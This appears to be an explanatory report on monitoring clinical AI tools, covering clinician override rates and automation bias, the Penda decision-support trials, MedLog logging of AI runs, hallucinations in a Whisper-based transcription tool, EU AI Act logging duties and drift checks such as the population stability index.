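Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of the gap can be explained by what following the advice required. When the team re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician follows that sort of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. The 58% is therefore probably an overestimate of how often the tool led clinicians into a mistake. Still, clinicians have less reason to recheck a mistake that the tool has just endorsed.

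In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checked every visit automatically and showed a green, yellow or red result. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but didn't have to change their decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one category was still red at the last check. The paper notes that a high share could mean clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or disagreed with them.

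Only half of the clinicians saw the alerts. The tool ran hidden for the others, so the team knew how many visits would end in red without it. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, which means the alerts were changing very little. The team could not have learned this from the first group's rate alone, because clinicians resolve some problems without prompting.

Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. Among those who saw the alerts, the share of visits left in red fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for the rest. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts. In this case, fewer overrides went with better care. (OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.)

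Even so, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of those where its rating of the treatment was green. Override counts can't include these errors, because there was no alert to reject.

A randomized trial then tested the automatic version with 103 clinical officers. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the tool, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool did improve the quality of the notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

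Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23.2% if it counts only outright rejections and 80.5% if it also counts partly followed advice. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Since far fewer decisions were outright rejections, the experts presumably thought that many clinicians who followed part of the advice should have followed all of it.

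### Automation bias in experiments

Clinicians may accept a wrong recommendation because they can't tell it is wrong, or because it came from a computer. The tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them is called automation bias. It is easiest to study in experiments, where researchers know the right answer and can compare how the same people respond to good and bad advice.

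The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

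| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who rates a mammogram wrongly despite a correct suggestion must have rejected the suggestion. The inexperienced readers therefore rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions. They replaced only about 20% of the wrong ones with the right rating, though they may have changed some others to a different wrong rating. Their overrides were a poor guide to which suggestions were wrong. The very experienced readers did better, rejecting 18% of the correct suggestions and correcting 45.5% of the wrong ones.

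The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, so the result doesn't depend on how good such systems were at the time. But an error rate of 30% is high, and nobody's treatment was at stake. In a real clinic, radiologists might be more careful because mistakes could harm patients, or less careful because errors are rarer. AHRQ warns that people monitor a highly reliable system poorly, so they may miss its few errors, and that they rely on it more under time pressure.

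*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably an odds ratio), while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to check. Explanations don't reliably help, and some increase trust in wrong recommendations.

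Similar effects occur with language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The physicians gained much less when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason for longer did not solve the problem.

Human checking sometimes works, however. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people had checked the text. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and the errors were common enough that the checkers had good reason to look for them. One wrong drug in a fluent note is harder to notice.

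### Pressure to accept

Clinicians sometimes accept a recommendation they believe is wrong. Scientific American reports that software flagged a patient of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, for sepsis. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that if she were given fluids, they could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. If Hart had obeyed, the record would have shown only an alert and a prompt response.

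Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for flagged patients unless a physician approved an override. Under such a rule, the override rate partly measures how easily nurses can reach a physician.

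Even a doctor who is free to override the tool may find it easier to agree. Accepting often takes one click, while overriding may require a written reason, which becomes a record that the doctor ignored the tool if it turns out to be right. Penda's rankings also pushed clinicians to comply. The physicians' ratings suggest this did more good than harm, because most of the red alerts were sound. The same rankings would do harm if the alerts became less accurate, since clinicians would still have a reason to clear them.

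A hospital can look for this pressure by letting staff record disagreement with an alert separately from their response to it. A nurse could then follow the protocol and still mark the alert as wrong.

### When a high rate is the right one

Tool A in the table shows that a low override rate can be a good sign. Its recommendations are nearly always correct, and clinicians catch most of the errors. A tool that works as intended can also have a high override rate.

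The tool described at the beginning flags 500 patients, of whom 120 have the disease. If accepting a flag means starting treatment, ideal clinicians would reject the other 380 flags, an override rate of 76%. A rate of 5% would be alarming, because clinicians would be treating at least 355 people who don't have the disease. But if accepting a flag only means examining the patient, the hospital wants a rate close to zero. No single rate is normal for every tool, and a hospital has to decide in advance what clinicians commit to when they accept a flag.

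People who see many false alarms start to dismiss alerts without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose clinicians dismiss 95% of this tool's correct flags and 95% of its false ones, so that s equals f. They then dismiss 114 of the 120 correct flags. If the tool later deteriorates and only 80 of its 500 flags are correct, the override rate is still 95%, because it no longer depends on the tool's accuracy. If clinicians instead accept 95% of flags without looking, the override rate stays at 5% even if the tool deteriorates.

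Sepsis alerts have a long history of false alarms. UC San Diego's *Artificial intelligence has the potential to transform medical care* describes how Gabriel Wardi, the health system's medical director for hospital sepsis, tried to have the record system warn staff about at-risk patients, but the early alerts were almost always wrong. At Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires staff to check each one. The policy keeps staff from dismissing alerts but also takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

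Some overrides have nothing to do with accuracy. While testing their alerts, Korom and colleagues found that acknowledging one red pop-up could trigger another check, which sometimes led to a series of inappropriate pop-ups. They also had to stop the tool from asking for diagnostic tests that Penda's clinics don't have. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, so even a correct alert about the prescription came too late to act on conveniently. A high override rate in any of these situations is a reason to fix the software or the workflow.

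### How to tell these explanations apart

The most direct method is to review recommendations that clinicians accepted. Tool A has 4 errors in 950 accepted recommendations, and tool B has 84. A random sample of 100 from each would most likely contain no errors for tool A and about nine for tool B. The chance of finding none in tool B's sample is about 1 in 10,000, so even a small review can distinguish tools this different.

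This assumes that reviewers recognize an error when they see one. In Korom and colleagues' study, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers who know what the clinician decided may also tend to approve it, so it is better not to tell them.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then examined the same patients, which let them notice what the notes left out, and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The team also compared the plans with the results of laboratory tests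 for common conditions.

This design can also distinguish agreement from deference, because it recorded the health worker's first plan. Accepting a suggestion that matches that plan reveals little about the model's influence, but if the health worker abandoned a correct plan for a wrong suggestion, the model probably caused the error. Most hospitals can't make this distinction from their records, because clinicians see the recommendation before they write down their own opinion.

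Another way to measure s is to insert seeded errors, which are known wrong recommendations, and count how many clinicians catch. Suppose they catch 18 out of 60. The estimate of s is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 43%. If reviewers have also estimated f by checking overrides of correct recommendations, the hospital can turn the formula around to estimate the error rate:

e = (o − f) / (s − f)

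With o = 5%, f = 1.6% and s = 30%, this gives an error rate of 12%, which is correct for tool B. But the uncertainty in s alone means the error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. Seeded errors are better for measuring whether people are paying attention than how often the tool is wrong.

Seeded errors also raise an ethical problem. Nobody should deliberately show a doctor a wrong dose for a real patient and rely on the doctor to notice. Software could reveal the error as soon as the doctor responds and block any order based on it, but this safeguard could fail too, and the exercise takes attention away from the patient. Using past cases in a training session is safer, but people there expect a test and read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. The results also depend on which errors are chosen, because a tenfold overdose is easier to catch than a missing allergy.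 Seeded errors are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well doctors catch mistakes.

The time people take to accept a recommendation is easier to measure. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. A doctor who signs a similar draft after ten seconds can't have read it properly. Long times are harder to interpret, because the doctor may have left the note open while talking to someone. A gradual fall in the typical time, with no change in note length, suggests that people are checking less.

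It also helps to look at each clinician's override rate. If 20 doctors receive the same number of recommendations, an overall rate of 5% could mean that each doctor rejects one in twenty, or that one doctor rejects all of them and the other 19 reject none. Doctors in the same clinic use the same tool on similar patients, so large differences between their rates probably come from how they use it. If an audit puts the tool's error rate at 8%, a doctor who overrides nothing in a long series of recommendations has probably accepted errors in about 8% of them.

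At the start of the Penda study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest override rates ended up to 20% of their visits with a red alert unresolved. By the end, they left none unresolved. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, overrides rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had lost interest in the tool. A clinician with a rate of zero could be excellent or could be changing the plan whenever a red alert appears, and only a review of that clinician's notes can show which.

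### Whether clinicians can be the safeguard

Regulators often rely on clinicians to catch an AI tool's errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a BMJ article, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. It argues that such review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. Doctors already have little time or attention to spare, and they would also have to detect errors in systems whose reasoning they can't inspect.

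In the article's example, a specialist considers a thyroid nodule a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who rejects it must explain and document the decision, and may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the tool was right.

In a Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly describe reviews that time pressure and automation bias have made superficial, so that oversight is "symbolic rather than substantive". The viewpoint is quoted here from HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a post on a health-information forum.

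Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the BMJ article, but there is a case for keeping clinicians in this role. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that much of the governance falls to the provider in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the setting. A regulator could not have seen the catheter in Hart's patient. Clinicians in Kenya kept 42% of the harmful advice out of the notes, and without them all of it would have gone in.

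One argument for less human review is that review worsens the results of good tools. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies of complex medical reasoning in which AI systems alone outperformed people who had access to them, though it notes that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The formula shows how this can happen. With tool B, clinicians correct 36 errors per 1,000 recommendations and reject 14 correct ones, so review helps on balance. If the tool's error rate fell to 1% and clinicians behaved as before, they would correct 3 errors and reject about 16 correct recommendations.

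This counts every mistake as equally serious and assumes that the error rate stays at 1%, but a silent failure would raise it. If a faulty update brought tool B's error rate back to 12%, a hospital that had abolished review would accept 120 errors per 1,000 instead of 84, and would have no overrides that might hint at the change. Review by clinicians can therefore be worth keeping even for a very accurate tool, provided it would catch a substantial share of errors when the tool fails. That depends on s, which few hospitals measure.

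The more practical disagreement is about what clinicians need to oversee medical AI. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough by itself. They say the clinician also needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene.

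Without waiting for an error, a hospital can check whether staff have the time and authority to override the AI. A doctor with 20 draft notes a day needs an hour and a half to review them at 4.5 minutes each. If the schedule allows 20 minutes, the doctor will have to sign most of them without a proper review. The hospital can also ask whether a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong can stop the protocol or has to find a physician first.

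## Missing logs

A hospital needs a record of an AI tool's recommendations to review the ones its clinicians accepted or compare how often each doctor overrides the tool. Noori and colleagues note that medicine has no widely adopted standard for recording each use of an AI tool, and designed MedLog to provide one. They modelled it on syslog, a protocol that lets computers and network equipment from different makers report events to a central server.

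Missing records can hide a decline in accuracy, but a gap in an otherwise complete log may also be the first sign that something has broken.

### What it takes to reconstruct one recommendation

Suppose a patient develops sepsis overnight, and a week later staff want to know why nobody started treatment until morning. The sepsis tool may not have run, or it may have used an old blood result, given a score just below the threshold, or raised an alert that somebody dismissed. Staff could determine which of these happened from the nine fields in a MedLog record.

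| Field | What it contains | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time of the run, time the software fetched the inputs, an ID for the event | Did the tool run, and when? |
| Model | The exact model and version | Did the failure begin with an update? |
| User | The person or program that started the run | Who or what asked for the recommendation? |
| Target | The patient or insurance claim concerned | Which patients did the failure affect? |
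| Inputs | The data, or the prompt and instructions | Was the model at fault, or the data? |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as retrieved documents | Did the search step find the wrong document? |
| Outputs | What the tool presented to people | What did the clinician see? |
| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient | Was the recommendation right? |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | Did anyone object at the time? |

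Some vendors supply a model card, a document that describes how they built and tested a model. It is the same for every patient, so it can't contain the answer to any of these questions.

If a model keeps learning after installation, its version number may not identify its exact state, so MedLog can store a snapshot of that state among the artifacts.

Inputs are probably the most valuable part of a log for explaining a failure. The team in Bern could trace BEACON's falling scores to old lactate results because the exported records included the age of every laboratory value. They would have seen from the outputs alone that scores were low before some patients' circulation failed, but not why.

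Some inputs, such as scans, are too large to copy into a log, so MedLog allows a reference to where the hospital stores them. This works only if the stored data don't change after the model reads them. If the laboratory corrects a result an hour later and the database overwrites the old value, the reference will lead to a number the model never received.

The outcome field is the hardest to fill, because outcomes arrive late and it is often unclear whether a recommendation affected them. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is. A doctor's statement that an alert prompted the treatment is better evidence than treatment beginning soon after the alert.

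Clinical trials have a similar problem. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, list limited auditability among the recurrent risks and ask how an inspector could reconstruct a decision that AI influenced. An AI tool may list the patients to consider for a trial even when the trial's protocol doesn't mention the tool. If nobody logged its runs, a patient it wrongly left out has no way to find out why they weren't invited.

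### Why the health record's own audit log is not enough

Electronic record systems keep an audit log of who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did. Researchers have used these logs to study how efficiently hospitals work and how promptly patients receive care. But as Noori and colleagues point out, the logs do not capture the use of AI models. A log may show that a nurse opened a chart at 3:10 and closed it a minute later, but not that the screen displayed a risk of 8%, which version of the model calculated it, or that the calculation used a day-old blood result.

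Many runs also happen without any user action. BEACON, for example, recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes. If a patient's score is wrongly low, staff have little reason to open it, so a log of user actions will contain few traces of the most dangerous errors.

Some record systems store the scores. Mount Sinai's system, for example, saves each no-show prediction with the appointment, but the hospital would still need the inputs and the model version to explain a wrong score.

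The two kinds of log work well together because MedLog's outcomes field can include audit log entries, such as the orders a doctor placed in the minutes after reading an alert.

### How a record is built

A MedLog record consists of several messages. When a run starts, the software gives the event an ID and sends the first message, which contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages repeat the ID and add the output, the outcome and any feedback.

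Suppose the sepsis tool starts a run at 2:00. The first message records the time, model version, patient and input values. A second later, another adds that the tool estimated a risk of 8% and raised no alert. A third adds a doctor's 9:00 order for antibiotics, and three days later a fourth adds the confirmed diagnosis.

If the software crashes just after 2:00, the first message is already in the log, so the record has inputs but no output. If the software logged only at the end of each run, a crashed run would leave no entry and look the same as one that never began. A hospital can also measure how often runs fail by counting both kinds of message. If it has 1,200 starts and 1,194 outputs, six runs failed, and their inputs may show why.

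Noori and colleagues recommend that a tool send alerts without waiting for the log, because a slow log server could delay an urgent alert. This is sensible, but it means an alert can reach a nurse even if its record is lost. The hospital therefore has to check separately whether the log is complete.

Tools built on language models may call the model many times to produce one answer, and MedLog links these calls with a shared ID. The sepsis reporting system in San Diego generates seven answers to the same question about a section of a patient's notes and uses the majority answer. If the log kept only that answer, a four-to-three vote would look the same as a unanimous one.

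### Four pilots, from thousands of records to millions

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog on four systems.

| System | Days | Patients | Records | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus monitoring, Ho Chi Minh City | 289 | 15 | 3,406 | 227 |
| Sepsis reporting, San Diego | 89 | 60 | 3,766 | 63 |
| BEACON, Bern | 114 | 212 | 223,840 | 1,056 |
| Missed appointments, New York | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | 3.7 |

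The number of records depends heavily on how often a model runs. BEACON runs every five minutes, so it produces 288 records per patient per day.

A hospital can't tell from a total whether records are missing unless it also knows how many there should be. In Bern, the hospital could calculate the expected number by multiplying the days patients spent in intensive care by 288. In New York, the model runs when someone books an appointment and then every night in the week before it, so an appointment booked a month ahead should have about eight runs.

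The tetanus pilot's log could not support such a check, because the system created a record only when the predicted probability crossed 50%. Six hours without a record could mean that the patient was at low risk, that the sensor had lost its connection to the bedside tablet, or that the laptop running the model was off. The system did send separate alerts when the sensor slipped or its signal was weak, which would explain some of the gaps. But if the model missed a deterioration, nobody could look up whether it had predicted 45% or 5%.

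### An example with 180 missing runs

Suppose a tool scores 100 patients every two hours, so the hospital expects 1,200 runs a day. One day the log contains only 1,020, or 85% of them. A manager who sees only the total might think it was a quiet day. But all 180 missing runs come from one ward with 15 patients, so the log is 0% complete for that ward and 100% complete for the others. The night before, the IT department had changed the interface that sends out that ward's patient data.

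The expected number of log entries should come from a source that doesn't depend on the tool, such as the list of admitted patients. If the hospital instead compared each day's log with the previous day's, it would get a false alarm whenever a ward closed and would never notice a ward that had been missing from the log since the tool was installed.

Either the model did not run for these 15 patients, or it ran and the records are missing. In the first case, the patients have no early warning, and staff may take the lack of alerts as a good sign. In the second, staff still see scores, but the hospital can't check them later. The hospital can distinguish these cases from each other and from a crash by looking in three places.

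| Where to look | The model never ran | It started and crashed | It ran but the records were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log for the ward | Nothing | First messages without outputs | Nothing |
| The model server's own count of requests | 1,020 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Patients' charts | No new scores | No new scores | A new score every two hours |

Anyone checking the charts should look at the time of each score, because the screen may still show the last score from before the change. Another method is to create a fictitious patient on the ward with values that should trigger an alert, and see whether an alert and a record appear. Adam Wright noticed the missing amiodarone reminder while using fictitious patients.

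If the log had contained all 1,200 runs but another ward's count had risen by 180, the model would be running and the records would list the wrong ward. The hospital would urgently have to check whether the alerts were going to the wrong nurses.

A gap can also be temporary, because MedLog lets a device without a network connection store its records and send them later. A log that is 85% complete tonight may be complete tomorrow, but the hospital shouldn't wait until then to find out whether the 15 patients are getting scores.

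Even if the model did run, the change that broke the log may also have damaged the inputs. Suppose 51 of the 1,020 logged runs (5%) are wrong. On the ward without a log, the new interface leaves out blood results, and 54 of the 180 runs (30%) are wrong. A report based on the log still gives an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 105 out of 1,200, or 8.75%. More than half of the errors are on the ward the report doesn't cover.

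A hospital that knows nothing about the missing runs can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. If all 180 missing runs were correct, the rate is 51 out of 1,200, or 4.25%. If all were wrong, it is 231 out of 1,200, or 19.25%. With only 12 missing runs and the same 5% error rate in the rest, the range would be about 5% to 6%. An accuracy figure from a log therefore means little unless the hospital also reports how complete the log is.

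### The transcription tool that deleted its recordings

Sometimes the evidence is missing because the vendor deliberately deleted it. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, describes a Nabla tool that transcribes and summarizes consultations. The tool used a version of OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, that Nabla had adapted to medical language. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Nabla's chief technology officer said the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons".

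Engineers and researchers had often seen Whisper invent text. In one study, computer scientists found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets. Two academics, Allison Koenecke at Cornell and Mona Sloane at the University of Virginia, went through thousands of snippets from a research archive and judged nearly 40% of the hallucinations harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper made up a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

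These figures don't give the error rate of Nabla's tool, because the snippets that Koenecke and Sloane examined were not medical consultations and Nabla had modified the model. Researchers can establish that a sentence was invented only if they still have the recording. As William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nobody could therefore repeat such a study on the 7 million visits.

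Nabla said it was working on the problem and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. Clinicians may remember the conversation well enough to do that right after the visit, but their memory is much less useful to someone investigating a complaint months later.

Reviewers need the audio as well as the transcript. Comparing a note with its transcript can show what the tool added while summarizing. But if the speech recognition put an invented drug into the transcript, the note and transcript will match, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

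Keeping recordings does raise privacy concerns, however. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to sign a form that would have let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with outside companies. A clinic could keep only a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks, with the patients' consent. If 3% of notes contain an invented statement, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one such note. Nabla may have changed its practice since Burke and Schellmann's report in October 2024.

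### Legal duties to keep logs

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the organization using it monitor its operation. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging inference events for all three purposes.

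Article 19 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems, such as hospitals.

None of these duties applies yet. An EU amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most medical AI falls under the later date. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the great majority of AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale.

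If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may cover many public hospitals. The exemption makes sense for manufacturers, but a tool's accuracy can fall even if its design stays the same.

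The Commission also has until August 2, 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit for devices covered by other safety laws that offer equal protection. Those limits could affect Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty would remain. Taylor Wessing adds that a proposed revision of the medical device rules could further reduce the AI Act's role in this field.

Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For medical tools, it doesn't specify whether a log must include the inputs or the clinician's response. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. For example, such a log might show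 that a nurse accepted a sepsis alert but not that a superior had ordered the nurse to.

Six months is also short compared with how long silent failures can last. The amiodarone rule was out of date for 39 months before anybody noticed. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could have identified patients from only the last 15% of that period. Regulators may well decide that a hospital using a tool to predict ten-year risk must keep its logs for much longer, since the six-month minimum applies only if it suits the tool's purpose.

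In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has long required hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. The rule is meant to protect that information from misuse, and a log of who opened which record helps do that. But the rule doesn't specifically require hospitals to log a model's version, inputs or recommendations.

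### Objections to logging everything

A complete log copies sensitive data into a second place, where someone could steal or misuse it. Noori and colleagues propose giving logs the same protections as health records, such as encryption, restricted access and coded identifiers. A log can also contain references instead of copies, so that a thief who got only the log would learn much less. In Bern, each log record pointed to cells in the hospital's research database.

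Vendors have a similar worry, because someone with enough logged inputs and outputs might be able to imitate their model or reconstruct its prompts. Contracts and technical safeguards can reduce this risk, but a vendor may still refuse to reveal intermediate steps.

Logs for risk scores need little storage, even with hundreds of thousands of records. BEACON's two models use about 900 calculated values. At 8 bytes each, these values would take up about 1.6 gigabytes for all 223,840 records. Images, audio and long prompts need far more space, and Noori and colleagues expect a hospital's logs to grow by gigabytes to terabytes a day.

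To save space, a hospital can log everything during a trial or after an update and only a sample at other times. Sampling can hide failures in small groups, such as Mount Sinai's evening appointments. A 1% random sample would have kept about 21 of those 2,122 predictions. Patients would have missed roughly 12 of the 21 appointments, while the model predicted 7. A hospital that compares dozens of small groups will find differences of that size by chance, so it would do better to keep every record from rare settings and sample the common ones.

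Another option is to keep detailed records only for unusual or high-risk cases. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out the routine cases that could reveal a slow decline. It is particularly unsuitable for detecting silent failures, because their outputs look normal.

Hospitals can also delete a tool's inputs early and keep only the times, model versions and scores for years. These records take up little space and would show when the tool began to flag fewer patients. But without the inputs, the hospital could not trace the drop to a cause such as a missing blood result.

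Hospitals may also fear that a log will become evidence against them in court, for example by showing that a doctor accepted a wrong recommendation within two seconds. A log that contains only references to outputs stored elsewhere can stay outside the legal medical record, though a court may still be able to demand it. Noori and colleagues list managing liability as a benefit of logging, presumably because a hospital can also use the log to show that its staff acted reasonably. Whether the log helps or hurts a hospital more probably depends on how good the hospital's practice is.

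Staff may also object, because a log that shows whether a doctor accepts every recommendation also lets a manager monitor how fast that doctor works. Noori and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a strong voice in the bodies that govern the log and presenting it as a way to learn. Coded names help, but everyone in a clinic with four doctors can guess who is who. If the hospital leaves out the user field, it can't tell one inattentive doctor from a clinic-wide problem.

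People may also change what they log to improve their figures. A department could halve its recorded errors by narrowing the definition of what must be logged. Comparing the log with an independently calculated number of runs would expose this, provided the department can't change that number too.

Even a perfect hospital log would miss some uses of AI. When a doctor uses a personal phone to ask a consumer chatbot about a patient, the hospital's systems have no record of it. Strict monitoring of the official tools could encourage more doctors to use chatbots this way.

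## Warning signs that can be read before outcomes are known

A hospital with complete logs can see a model's inputs and scores the same evening, even if it needs weeks to confirm which patients were ill. It can compare them with data from an earlier period in which it had confirmed that the model worked. Guan and colleagues describe the general form of such checks: choose a reference period, calculate how much a recent period differs from it, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. Some checks require only counting, while others require training additional models.

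### Checks that only need counting

The simplest check is the share of inputs that are missing when the model runs. The hospital has to count missing inputs before the software fills the gaps with averages or old values, because afterwards the data look complete. It should also count them separately for each ward, because a hospital-wide figure can hide a failure on one ward. If 2% of lactate results are normally missing and a ward with 3% of the patients loses all of its lactate results, the hospital-wide figure rises only to about 5%.

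Data delay is the age of a value when the model uses it. An average can hide a serious delay. If 95% of results are one hour old and 5% are a day old, the average age is just over two hours. Counting the runs that use a value older than a set limit is more useful. In Bern, this count would have shown how often BEACON, the intensive care model whose scores fell as lactate results aged, used a result nearly a day old. The limit has to suit the test, since a day-old cholesterol result is still good.

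Comparing the number of runs with the expected number shows whether the model ran at all. The alert rate can reveal faults that leave the number of runs unchanged. When one of the three clinics in the earlier example stopped sending blood results, the tool still scored every patient, but its alerts fell from 500 a month to 333. Chance alone would rarely move a count of 500 by more than about 45, so it is an unlikely explanation for this drop. Small counts are much less informative. A ward that averages ten alerts a month will have five or fewer in about one month in fifteen even when nothing has changed.

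The number of alarms also depends on rules outside the model. After a BEACON alarm, the software suppresses further alarms for a set period, which it lengthens for patients who remain at high risk. The number of alarms could therefore rise much less than the number of high scores. A hospital with such rules should count the scores above the threshold as well as the alarms.

The distribution of all scores can reveal changes that don't affect the alerts. If the typical score falls from 6% to 3% but the sickest patients still score above a threshold of 15%, the number of alerts stays the same. But the periods compared have to be similar. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues found that 39.8% of night-time alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% of daytime alerts. They suggest that nursing and treatment during the day make patients' pulse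 waves more variable and the model less certain. A hospital that compared one month's nights with another month's days would find a large shift even if nothing was wrong with the model.

### The population stability index

A hospital can summarize a change in a whole distribution with the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring. It divides the values into groups and compares the share of patients in each group before and after:

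PSI = Σ (a − b) · ln(a / b)

Here a is a group's share in the reference period, b is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. A group contributes zero if its share hasn't changed and a positive amount otherwise, because a − b and ln(a / b) have the same sign.

Suppose a laboratory value used to be missing in 10% of patients and is now missing in 30%.

| Group | Before (a) | Now (b) | a − b | ln(a / b) | Contribution |
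|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value missing | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −1.099 | 0.220 |
| Value present | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.251 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.270 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, gives the customary interpretation. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. By this standard, 0.27 is substantial. But these limits are rules of thumb from lending. The review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who argue that the limit should depend on the number of people and groups.

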